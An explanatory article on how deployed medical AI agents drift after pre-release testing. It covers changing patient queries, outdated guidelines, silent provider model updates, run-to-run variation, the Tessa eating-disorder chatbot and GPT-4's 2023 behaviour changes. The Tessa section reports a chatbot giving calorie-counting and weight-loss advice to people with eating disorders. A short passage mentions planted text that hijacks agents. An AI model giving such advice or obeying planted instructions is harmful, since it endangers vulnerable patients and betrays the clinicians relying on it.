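# How medical AI agents change after testing: model drift, stale data and degrading prompts

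## What a medical AI agent is made of and which parts change

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM with instructions, information sources and tools attached, so that it can carry out tasks as well as write. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define an agent by a loop in which it takes a goal from a person, splits the goal into smaller tasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises its plan, while people check far less often than it acts. Medical agents answer patients' questions, look up records, order tests and draft prescriptions.

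After an agent is tested and released, a clinic may use it for months or years. During that time, the patients, the medical evidence, the underlying model and the instructions can all change without anyone attacking the system. Model drift means any change over time in how a deployed system behaves or performs, whatever the cause. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) scored 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 76% had fully working links to outside knowledge such as guidelines or drug databases. About 98% had no means of detecting drift, and the one exception had only partial safeguards. The review covered published papers rather than products used in clinics, so commercial systems may do better.

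### One message, from arrival to reply

The blood-pressure agent is an invented example. A clinic uses it to answer patients' messages about blood-pressure medicines. The clinic buys it from a software company (the vendor), which built it on a general-purpose language model (the base model) rented from another company (the provider).

A patient writes that she has felt dizzy on standing since she started a second medicine, and asks whether to take tonight's dose. The agent's software inserts her message into a prompt template, a fixed text that contains the model's instructions for each request and slots for patient data. Here the instructions are to use plain words, rely on the guideline passages supplied, never change a dose, and pass any mention of fainting, chest pain or a fall to a nurse at once. The software fills another slot with details from her record: her age, both medicines with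 their start dates, and her last clinic readings. Then, in a step called retrieval, a search program finds the passages in a library of guideline documents that best match her message and adds them to the prompt.

The base model receives all of this as one long text. Its first output is a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. This one requests the readings the patient took at home during the past week, which are low. The software adds them to the text and runs the model again. The model then outputs a second tool call, which books a nurse to phone the patient that afternoon, and a reply to her: dizziness on standing is a known effect of these medicines, she should sit down when it happens, and the nurse will tell her before tonight's tablet is due whether to take it.

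Most of that would have looked the same to the patient if one part had been faulty. The reply would have been just as fluent if the library had held an old guideline or a record field had shown last year's readings.

### Who controls each part

Three companies and a few thousand patients influence that exchange, and the clinic oversees only some of it. The arrangement for the invented agent is as follows.

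| What can change | Who controls it | Does the clinic hear of a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' messages | Nobody; patients write what they like | No notice exists, though the message log shows it to anyone who looks |
| The correct answer | Guideline committees, drug regulators, researchers | Yes, by publication, but nobody addresses the notice to the agent |
| Base model | The provider | Of a retirement, if the vendor passes the notice on; of an unannounced change, no |
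| Prompt template | The vendor | Only if the contract requires it |
| Guideline library | The vendor, or the clinic if it keeps its own | Yes if the clinic keeps it; otherwise only if the contract requires it |
| Record system and tools | The record system's supplier and the clinic's IT staff | Of a new version, probably; of a redefined field inside it, perhaps not |

The clinic buys its agent from a vendor, which buys access to the base model from a provider, so the provider sends official retirement notices to the vendor, not the clinic. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets at least six months' notice before the retirement of a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with an email to customers who are using the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets at least 60 days for publicly released models. These periods can be short compared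 with the life of a medical product. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, so a vendor that had tested its agent on that model had 61 days to choose another and test again. Providers also retire tools that vendors use with the model. OpenAI scheduled November 30, 2026 shutdowns for both its stored reusable prompts, where a vendor might have kept a template, and its Evals platform, where the vendor might have kept its tests.

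Requests to a retired model fail, but a change made under the same model name produces no such sign. According to Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, a hosted model's name covers the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) and the provider's own system prompts, retrieval, tools, safety filters, generation settings, serving software and hardware. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 hosted model endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers replied that they could not share details and two did not answer.

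The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in that monitoring. However, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of a label that OpenAI returns with its answers to identify the configuration in use, and concluded that none of six model names, including dated versions, stayed stable enough for an auditor to rely on. Both results can be right, because a new label shows that something in the serving set-up differs, which may be only the hardware, and the answers may not change. A clinic therefore cannot tell from the label whether the answers have changed too.

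The record system can also change unnoticed. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a routine update to a hospital's record software may change its internal definition of a variable, causing errors in a prediction model that uses that variable. In the blood-pressure agent, a field called "latest reading" might begin to include readings from home as well as from the clinic, while the template still described it as a clinic reading.

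### The expected error at time t

A single expression holds all of these changes:

R_t = E over x drawn from P_t of loss( f_t(x), y_t(x) )

Here t is a date, and t = 0 is the day of the test before release. A request x is a patient's message together with her situation. P_t is the mix of requests that arrive around date t, including which patients write, what they ask and how they word it. f_t is the whole agent as it runs on that date, including the base model, the template, the library and the tools, and f_t(x) is what the agent does with the request. y_t(x) is the right response according to the medical knowledge of that date. The loss measures how bad the gap between f_t(x) and y_t(x) is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one. E is the average over the whole mix, so R_t is the error the clinic should expect per request at date t.

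A test before release estimates R_0. Using that estimate for R_t assumes that P, f and y have not changed, or that any changes did not matter.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of messages are routine and the agent gets 2% of those wrong, while the other 10% involve side effects and several medicines and it gets 20% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is R_0 = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038. The clinic then takes over the patients of a cardiology practice, and the share of harder messages rises to 30%. The error rate becomes 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074, nearly double, although the agent has not changed. This kind of change in P is called a query shift.

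The error can also rise when the patients stay the same but y changes. Suppose a new guideline reverses the advice on a drug that 5% of messages concern and that the agent had always handled correctly. The same replies are now wrong, and the error rises from 0.038 to 0.088. This is data staleness, which means relying on information that was once correct but has since been superseded. Freezing the agent does not protect against it, because f has to change with y for R_t to stay the same.

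f can change through prompt template degradation, in which the vendor's template may accumulate edits or stop fitting the base model, or through a provider update, in which the provider changes the base model with or without notice. Suppose an update cuts the error on hard messages from 20% to 12% but raises the error on routine ones from 2% to 4%. The overall error rises from 0.038 to 0.048 at the original clinic, but falls from 0.074 to 0.064 at the clinic with the heart patients. So a provider can truthfully announce a better model while a particular clinic ends up with a worse agent, and neither would know without measuring the error on that clinic's own messages.

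### Covariate shift, concept drift, speed and severity

Two of these changes had names in statistics long before language models existed. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write this as P_s(X) ≠ P_t(X) with P_s(Y | X) = P_t(Y | X), where X is the input, Y is the right answer, s marks the original data and t the new data. Their example is a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. In concept drift, the link between input and right answer changes, P_s(Y | X) ≠ P_t(Y | X), as when a revised guideline gives the same patient a different diagnosis. For the blood-pressure agent, the heart patients are a covariate shift and the reversed advice is concept drift.

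An expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has tried to make these terms practical for manufacturers. Its paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), adds target drift, a change in how common each outcome is, such as a rise in pneumonia during a pandemic. The paper's most telling example is a covariate shift in which a software update to mammography machines slightly altered the images, and an unchanged breast-screening AI began to recall three times as many women. The group also points out that a covariate shift can matter even when the model stays accurate. If treatment starts above a fixed risk score and the population changes, the number of people treated changes too.

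These categories were developed around prediction models that a manufacturer trains and controls, so they don't fit a rented base model well. The group classifies changes in a model's own decision logic as concept drift, and gives the example of a manufacturer resetting a decision threshold. A provider update also changes the decision logic, but it comes from an outside company that may not know the clinic uses its model. Keeping f and y separate, as the formula does, avoids confusing these cases.

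Rotalinti and colleagues then grade drift by speed and severity, which they call velocity and magnitude. Abrupt drift appears within days or weeks, and gradual drift over perhaps five to ten years. Severity has no universal unit, but it might be expressed as a fall in an accuracy measure or as the number of patients whose care would differ. They want manufacturers to set two thresholds in advance, one that triggers a warning and a higher one that triggers action. A sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify suspending it at once. A slow, small drift in a decision aid may need only closer watching and a planned recalibration, although even a small drift can matter where the stakes are high.

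On that scale, nearly all changes to a rented base model are abrupt, and the slow changes occur in patients and medicine. No such model stays in service long enough to show a ten-year drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was retired fourteen months after its dated release. Some researchers also argue that language models need not degrade as older prediction models do.

Detecting a fall in performance is easier than finding its cause. The group suggests first checking whether performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the population or in measurement, and then reviewing definitions and labels. It concedes that working out how much each of several simultaneous causes contributed remains an open problem. It gives the manufacturer the main duty to monitor, including under predetermined change control plans, which set out a product's modifications in advance. Regulators mostly check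 that the monitoring exists.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model from Epic Systems, a maker of record software, that alerted staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts since COVID-19 patients began to arrive. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that withdrew the model, describe this as concept drift, because a fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not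 measure the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them might rightly have set off alerts. That change in patients would be a covariate shift. In either case, no test in 2019 could have included the new disease.

### Random variation and deliberate attack

An agent can give two different answers to the same message on the same afternoon without any drift. Most models are designed to pick each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Chauvin and colleagues describe a second, unintentional source of variation. Providers process requests in batches with other customers' traffic and on varying hardware, which slightly changes the underlying probabilities from one request to the next. A vendor cannot always reduce the randomness in word choice. Anthropic, for example,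 removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

The variation is large enough to matter in medicine. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system reviewed each patient's medicines ten times on identical inputs, and the outputs were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%). The language model that scored those outputs, an LLM judge, was about five times steadier, so most of the spread came from the reviewing system. Stronger models vary too. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions with identical settings. In one benchmark, the model gave the same set of answers every time on 71% to 75% of the questions, depending on how it worked through the evidence.

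When an agent uses tools, its actions can vary between runs as well as its words. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models carry out 50 tasks in a simulated record system, five times each with every input fixed. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed the order in some runs but not others, and on 28 the orders it placed differed in a code, a recorded value or a dose. The benchmark marked all five runs as failures on 22 of the 43 tasks, so its score did not reflect these differences. With the temperature close to zero, the same model still diverged between runs on 11 of 21 ordering tasks. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and the researchers say the study shows that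 such divergence exists, not how common it is elsewhere.

R_t in the formula already includes this variation, because f_t(x) is one draw from a range of possible responses and R_t averages over the draws. Drift is a change in the range itself, and distinguishing it from ordinary variation requires sending the same prompt many times. Chauvin and colleagues use the one-letter prompt "x". They record the probabilities that the model gives to its possible first tokens (words or pieces of words), average the logarithms of these probabilities over one batch of requests and then over a later batch, and calculate S, the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether S is large, they pool the readings, split them at random many times and recompute S for each split. A real S that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones would rarely arise by chance. For live monitoring they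 used a stricter test, reporting a change only when S was at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's own recent average. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method cannot show what changed or whether any patient would get a worse answer. It also requires a provider that discloses the probabilities, and fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they surveyed did so.

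The same caution applies to results in clinical journals. Guan and colleagues cite a study that asked GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and found that its answers differed 25.5% of the time. That figure includes both drift and chance variation, and separating them requires knowing how often its answers would have differed within the same hour.

Syed and colleagues describe how attackers can plant text in a web page, an email or a database record that an agent may then treat as an instruction. Drift happens without an attacker, and defences against planted text do not stop it.

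### Certification and monitoring

Pre-deployment certification is a decision, based on tests done before release, that a stated version is fit for a stated use. Ristea and Mavroudis split the claim behind such a decision into two parts: that some configuration had the property in question when it was tested, and that the system people now reach under the same name is that configuration. Careful testing supports only the first part, and the second can become false as soon as the next day. Their concern is with f. Medical agents pose a further difficulty because P and y lie outside the product. Even if a vendor could prove that nothing in the agent had changed, R_t might no longer equal R_0.

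Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with rules for acting on the results. Guan and colleagues give the basic rule, which is to raise an alarm when performance on recent cases falls below performance on the original validation data by more than a preset margin. This requires correct answers for the recent cases, which in practice take clinicians' time to produce. Without those answers, a clinic can still compare the pattern of the agent's outputs with an earlier period, which can show that something has changed but not whether performance has fallen. Some patients will have received bad answers before the alarm goes off, so only a test before release can keep an unfit agent from reaching any patients.

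No single measurement detects changes in all three of P, y and f. A reference set is a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers that the clinic runs again at intervals. It holds P and y constant, so it reveals only changes in f. The blood-pressure agent could score 96% on its reference set every night while patients began asking about a drug that the set barely covers, or while a new guideline made several of the agreed answers wrong. Someone has to compare this month's messages with last year's to detect the change in patients' questions, and a clinician has to check the agent's replies against current medicine to detect the outdated answers.

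## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot that changed after its trial

Tessa was a chatbot for women at high risk of developing an eating disorder. Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities wrote its conversations with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. The mental-health chatbot company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software and ran it. Tessa did well in a randomised trial, but seventeen months after the results were published, it was giving dieting advice to people who said they had an eating disorder.

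### The scripted version and its trial

Tessa's programme, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight sessions on topics such as media images, exercise and bingeing. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe the chatbot in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. It asked prewritten questions in a fixed order. An algorithm classed users' comments as positive, negative or unsure to help the software pick a prewritten reply with a suitable tone. Users could type their own questions, but the script rarely had answers. When one user asked how to do what a session had just suggested, Tessa gave a stock reply that it did not yet know, then repeated the same prompt.

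Prewritten replies could still do harm. When one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, Tessa responded with scripted praise for the user's hard work. To find such replies, the researchers read the transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users in no more than 60 hours. After rewriting many replies, they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments. They advised developers to keep reading transcripts even after finishing a programme, because any later change can introduce a fault. Tessa's unsubscribe function, for example, failed only after the researchers added a reminder message in January 2020.

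*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2021) reports the trial, which randomised 700 women at high risk and followed them for six months. According to the medical news site MDedge, 352 women got the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list, and their average age was 21.

| Outcome, chatbot against waiting list | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | d = −0.20 (p = .03) | d = −0.19 (p = .04) |
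| Belief that thin is ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 (p = .003) | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (1.26 to 3.59) |

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and negative values favour the chatbot. By convention 0.2 is a small effect. The last row matters most for a prevention programme, though the researchers claimed only that Tessa "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board, told MDedge that using a waiting list as the control makes it hard to know how the chatbot compares with other interventions.

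### The upgrade in 2022

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and Cass ran it free of charge. Later that year, Cass gave its chatbots, including Tessa, a generative component, which composes new text instead of picking it from a list. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed the addition in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). He called it an "enhanced question and answer feature", part of a systems upgrade. Cass made the change itself rather than receiving it in a base-model provider's update.

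According to Chan and colleagues' account of the tested version, the function that recognised and responded to questions came from X2AI's general platform, not the researchers' script, and a question mark could trigger it. Cass probably added the new component by upgrading that shared function for all its chatbots and left the eight sessions unchanged, though this is an inference from the two descriptions.

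The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation. Tessa had advised her to eat "healthy" snacks such as fruit instead of a bag of chips. NEDA passed on Ostroff's screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws said in KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* that the reply was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said the research team had not written it. These statements could both be true if the text came from elsewhere on the company's platform. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*, a study of the company's general chatbot, Tess, lists a module of 27 messages with eating tips, but no direct evidence links the snack reply to that module.

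Rauws said that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer early in 2023, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it at once. Rauws gave no details, citing the user's privacy. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, did not know which incident Rauws meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before the withdrawal, perhaps without realising that software had composed it.

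### The dieting advice and the withdrawal

On March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and expand its use of Tessa. NPR reported the closure on May 24, and many people went to the website to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, Maxwell asked whether safe weight loss was possible without engaging the eating disorder, and the chatbot answered yes.

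Tessa advised Maxwell to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) reports that Maxwell then mentioned having used skinfold calipers, which measure body fat, while ill, and Tessa suggested where to buy some. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tested Tessa by writing that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it also advised her to count calories.

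A doctor might give similar advice to a patient who needs to lose weight and has no history of an eating disorder, but focusing on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse. Tessa's replies could have passed a check of nutritional accuracy alone.

Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that Sarah Chase, a NEDA vice-president, called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted the comments after seeing screenshots. On May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

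### What NEDA and Cass disagree about

NEDA suggested that outsiders had interfered with Tessa. In an email that appears in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson said that Cass had reported "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot. A NEDA statement to the news network Cheddar went further and called it "hacked". Rauws at first avoided saying whether Tessa had generative AI, and said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) only that some Cass chatbots did. Once Rauws had confirmed the upgrade, the hacking claim was no longer needed to explain what had happened. Maxwell's questions were also ones that any worried visitor might ask.

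The two sides disagree about who authorised the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. Rauws said the contract covered it. In its statement to Cheddar, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". None of these reports quotes the contract. If it let Cass upgrade its software without asking NEDA, Rauws's account of the contract and Thompson's claim that NEDA was never told could both be true.

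The source of the dieting advice is clearer than the source of the snack reply. Rauws told The New York Times that "this feature" had broken its guidelines 0.1% of the time, which links the advice to the generative component.

That percentage comes from Cass's count for the holiday weekend, about 25 unhealthy messages among 25,000. Thompson later put the weekend's total at 28,000. The 25,000 were messages exchanged, so they probably include those users sent. If users sent half of them, the rate among Tessa's replies was 0.2%, and the rate among its answers to questions about weight must have been higher. Cass didn't count users, so the unhealthy messages could have gone to about 25 people or only a few.

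There is no count for the period before that weekend. Thompson first gave Gizmodo a figure of 2,500 users, then told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that". Ostroff's complaint dates from the months before that weekend, and people who received bad advice may not have reported it.

### The tested system and the one in use

| Component | Tested version | NEDA's website, May 2023 |
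|---|---|---|
| Eight sessions | The researchers' script | Still running, according to NEDA |
| Users' own questions | Usually a stock reply, then back to the script | Generated answers to at least some |
| Reading of users' comments | An algorithm for tone, which helped select prewritten replies | AI of some kind; any changes unknown |
| Crisis module | Certain words led to a crisis hotline | No reported change |
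| Users | Women at high risk, with no current eating disorder | Anyone who opened the page |
| Review of transcripts | Monthly, by the researchers, during development | Corrections when users reported a problem |

The trial compared the complete version described in the left-hand column with no programme. Its results were still the best evidence available for a woman at high risk who worked through the eight sessions without asking questions, provided that nobody had edited the script. They did not support the generated answers, because the tested version had none. The finding on onset is the hardest to apply to the changed version, because it depends on how many people fell ill over six months, and a component that recommends calorie deficits could plausibly raise that number. The results never covered people who already had an eating disorder.

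The component that failed had not been in the trial, but some later writing does not make this clear. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, cites a chatbot suspended in 2023, evidently Tessa, as a case of flaws emerging despite validation in randomised trials. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* makes the fairer criticism that even the tested version of Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge users' comments. That algorithm could select the wrong prewritten reply, as the transcripts show, but it could not write a diet plan.

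### Whether an earlier check would have caught the fault

Cass added the component after February 2022 and before the end of that year, so it had been in place for at least five months when Maxwell tried it. If Thompson is right that NEDA would have refused the change, a notice could have prevented the harm altogether, depending on its wording. NEDA might not have questioned a line about an enhanced question-and-answer feature, but it probably would have questioned a statement that Tessa could now write its own replies to people at risk of eating disorders.

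Rerunning the trial's conversations would have revealed the change only if the rerun included difficult messages. A test user who answered cooperatively through all eight sessions might never have triggered the new component. But the researchers' transcripts also contained users' questions, such as whether to eat when hungry or at set mealtimes. Any generated answer to these would have been noticeable on the first run because it wouldn't have matched anything in the script. Software could also compare every live reply with the script and flag the first generated one on the day it appeared.

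Testers had to ask the right questions to detect both the harm and the change. Before Tessa was withdrawn, Gizmodo's reporters typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly", and it failed to respond. *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reports that Tessa sent WIRED's reporters only scripted and repetitive messages. Maxwell and Conason, who knew what people with eating disorders ask, each got dieting advice in a single conversation.

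If a share p of messages is harmful, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The researchers had each read at least 4,000 lines a month, in two hours or less. At Cass's rate of 0.1%, one researcher reading that much would have had a 98% chance of finding a harmful message in the first month. The rate was probably lower before the publicity, when fewer visitors were asking about weight loss. At 0.01%, one reader's chance in a month falls to 33%, and reaching 95% takes about seven and a half months. At that lower rate, the original team of seven, reading 28,000 lines, would have had a 94% chance within a month. These chances would be somewhat lower for a reader who samples whole conversations, because harmful messages cluster in a few of them. Searching all the transcripts for "calorie" would have been quicker than reading samples.

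In the formula, f changed in 2022 and P changed in the last week of May 2023, when traffic rose by 600% and the new users asked about dieting. The scripted Tessa contained no diet advice, so it would not have given any in response to the same questions.

### Since the withdrawal

Thompson said in June 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. Sharp, Marini and colleagues write in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) that, to their knowledge, Tessa has not returned to public use. They also point out that users, not researchers, reported the fault.

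Their own chatbot, JEM, is fully scripted. When a typed message matches nothing in the script, JEM sends a fixed reply and contact details for crisis services. In its first six months in each country, JEM handled 6,862 sessions in Australia and 1,332 in Canada. Users reported no adverse events, although Tessa's early record also relied on what users chose to report. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested another scripted chatbot with 60 people awaiting treatment. Eating-disorder symptoms fell more in the chatbot group than among people who received information sheets. The clinicians and former patients who helped design the chatbot had judged prewritten replies the safest choice.

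According to the trial-listing site Power, Fitzsimmons-Craft now heads a study that will test a chatbot from another company, Wysa, with 400 participants aged 13 to 17. People with eating disorders can also put the same questions to general-purpose chatbots. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) warns that these often promote harmful behaviour, and that companies released them without a systematic way to find and correct such effects.

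## Hosted models that changed after release: GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

Cass changed Tessa's software itself. A vendor that rents its base model may find its product behaving differently without having touched anything.

### Moving names, dated versions and retirement

Every request to a hosted model includes the model's name. Some are moving names, which carry no date, and the provider can change which version they refer to. Others are dated versions, which include a release date or version number, and customers reasonably expect the model under such a name to stay the same. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, which tested four models on July 5, 2025. They requested "gpt-4o" from OpenAI and "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" from Anthropic. Anyone who repeats the study with the same names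 might get a different model from OpenAI without notice, but should get either the same model or an error from Anthropic.

A dated version only postpones the change. When the provider retires it, the vendor has to move to another model, and all the differences between the two reach patients at once. Requests for a retired model do not always return an error. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. On January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Six days earlier it had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. Together AI listed both redirections in its public changelog, but a vendor that did not read it would have kept receiving answers, now from a model it had never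 tested.

Dated versions may change less before they are retired, though the evidence is thin. Chauvin and colleagues monitored token probabilities hourly between June and December 2025. They detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and one change in the undated gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. The two also have different hosts, so the dated version may not explain the difference. Of the 37 changes they suspected across all models, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A vendor willing to maintain the hardware could run its own copy of such a model and avoid both silent changes and forced retirement.

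### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In 2023 OpenAI offered March and June versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked all four the same questions. They added no system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. All four models are long obsolete, and the results matter now as a record of how much behaviour can change in three months.

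| Task (number of questions) | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% | Up 2 points |
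| Short programs (50) | Ran as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | About 25% | 27.4% | About 10% to 12.2% |

(A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, ends in 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

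GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction to GPT-4, so the table does not show a general decline. A customer could not have guessed from the word "update" how either model had changed.

For the prime-number test, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, nearly all between 1,000 and 20,000. The prompt told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In March, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, and the step-by-step instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it wrote about four characters per answer, essentially just yes or no, and the instruction barely changed its accuracy, from 51.0% to 51.1%.

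The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite. Based on the researchers' breakdown of its errors, it was right on 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites. Its accuracy would therefore have seemed to collapse or to be nearly perfect, depending on whether the test used only primes or only composites.

The code test used 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs and checks their output. The prompt asked for the code only. In June both models began to wrap their programs in the punctuation that chat windows use to display code. LeetCode rejected the result, so far fewer of GPT-4's programs ran as delivered in June than in March. Once the researchers removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

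### Changed behaviour or lost ability

The first version of the paper lacked the composite numbers and the cleaned-up code scores, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive for the provider to repeat. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, affects which of those abilities the model displays for a given prompt, and providers do it regularly. One would therefore expect behaviour to change between versions while ability stays much the same.

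They tested this with 500 composite numbers of their own, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. They believed that both versions were guessing and differed only in which answer they guessed.

Chen and colleagues' later figures, which include composites, still show accuracy falling from 84% to 51%. These figures only partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composite numbers in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Asked about one of these, 16,450, the March model noted that the number is even and stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases. The March model, then, could spot obvious composites but guessed at the rest, while the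 June model gave nearly every number the same answer.

The two teams also disagree about what the March model was doing when it wrote out its steps. For 19,997, it listed every prime up to 139 and wrote that none divides the number, but showed no division. Narayanan and Kapoor think the model was pretending to do the calculation. Chen and colleagues read eight such answers, found the logic mostly sound, and attributed the mistakes to arithmetic, such as the claim that 3 does not divide 4,323. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right on the main point, that a model that has stopped writing out steps has not necessarily lost the ability to take them. The code results, once cleaned up, point to an improvement.

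Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to anyone with a product built on the model, because deployed code may break when the model's behaviour changes. They add that OpenAI at that time kept dated versions for only a few months. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a Columbia computer scientist who had built data interfaces on GPT, said that developers come to trust a behaviour "and then the behavior changes without you knowing".

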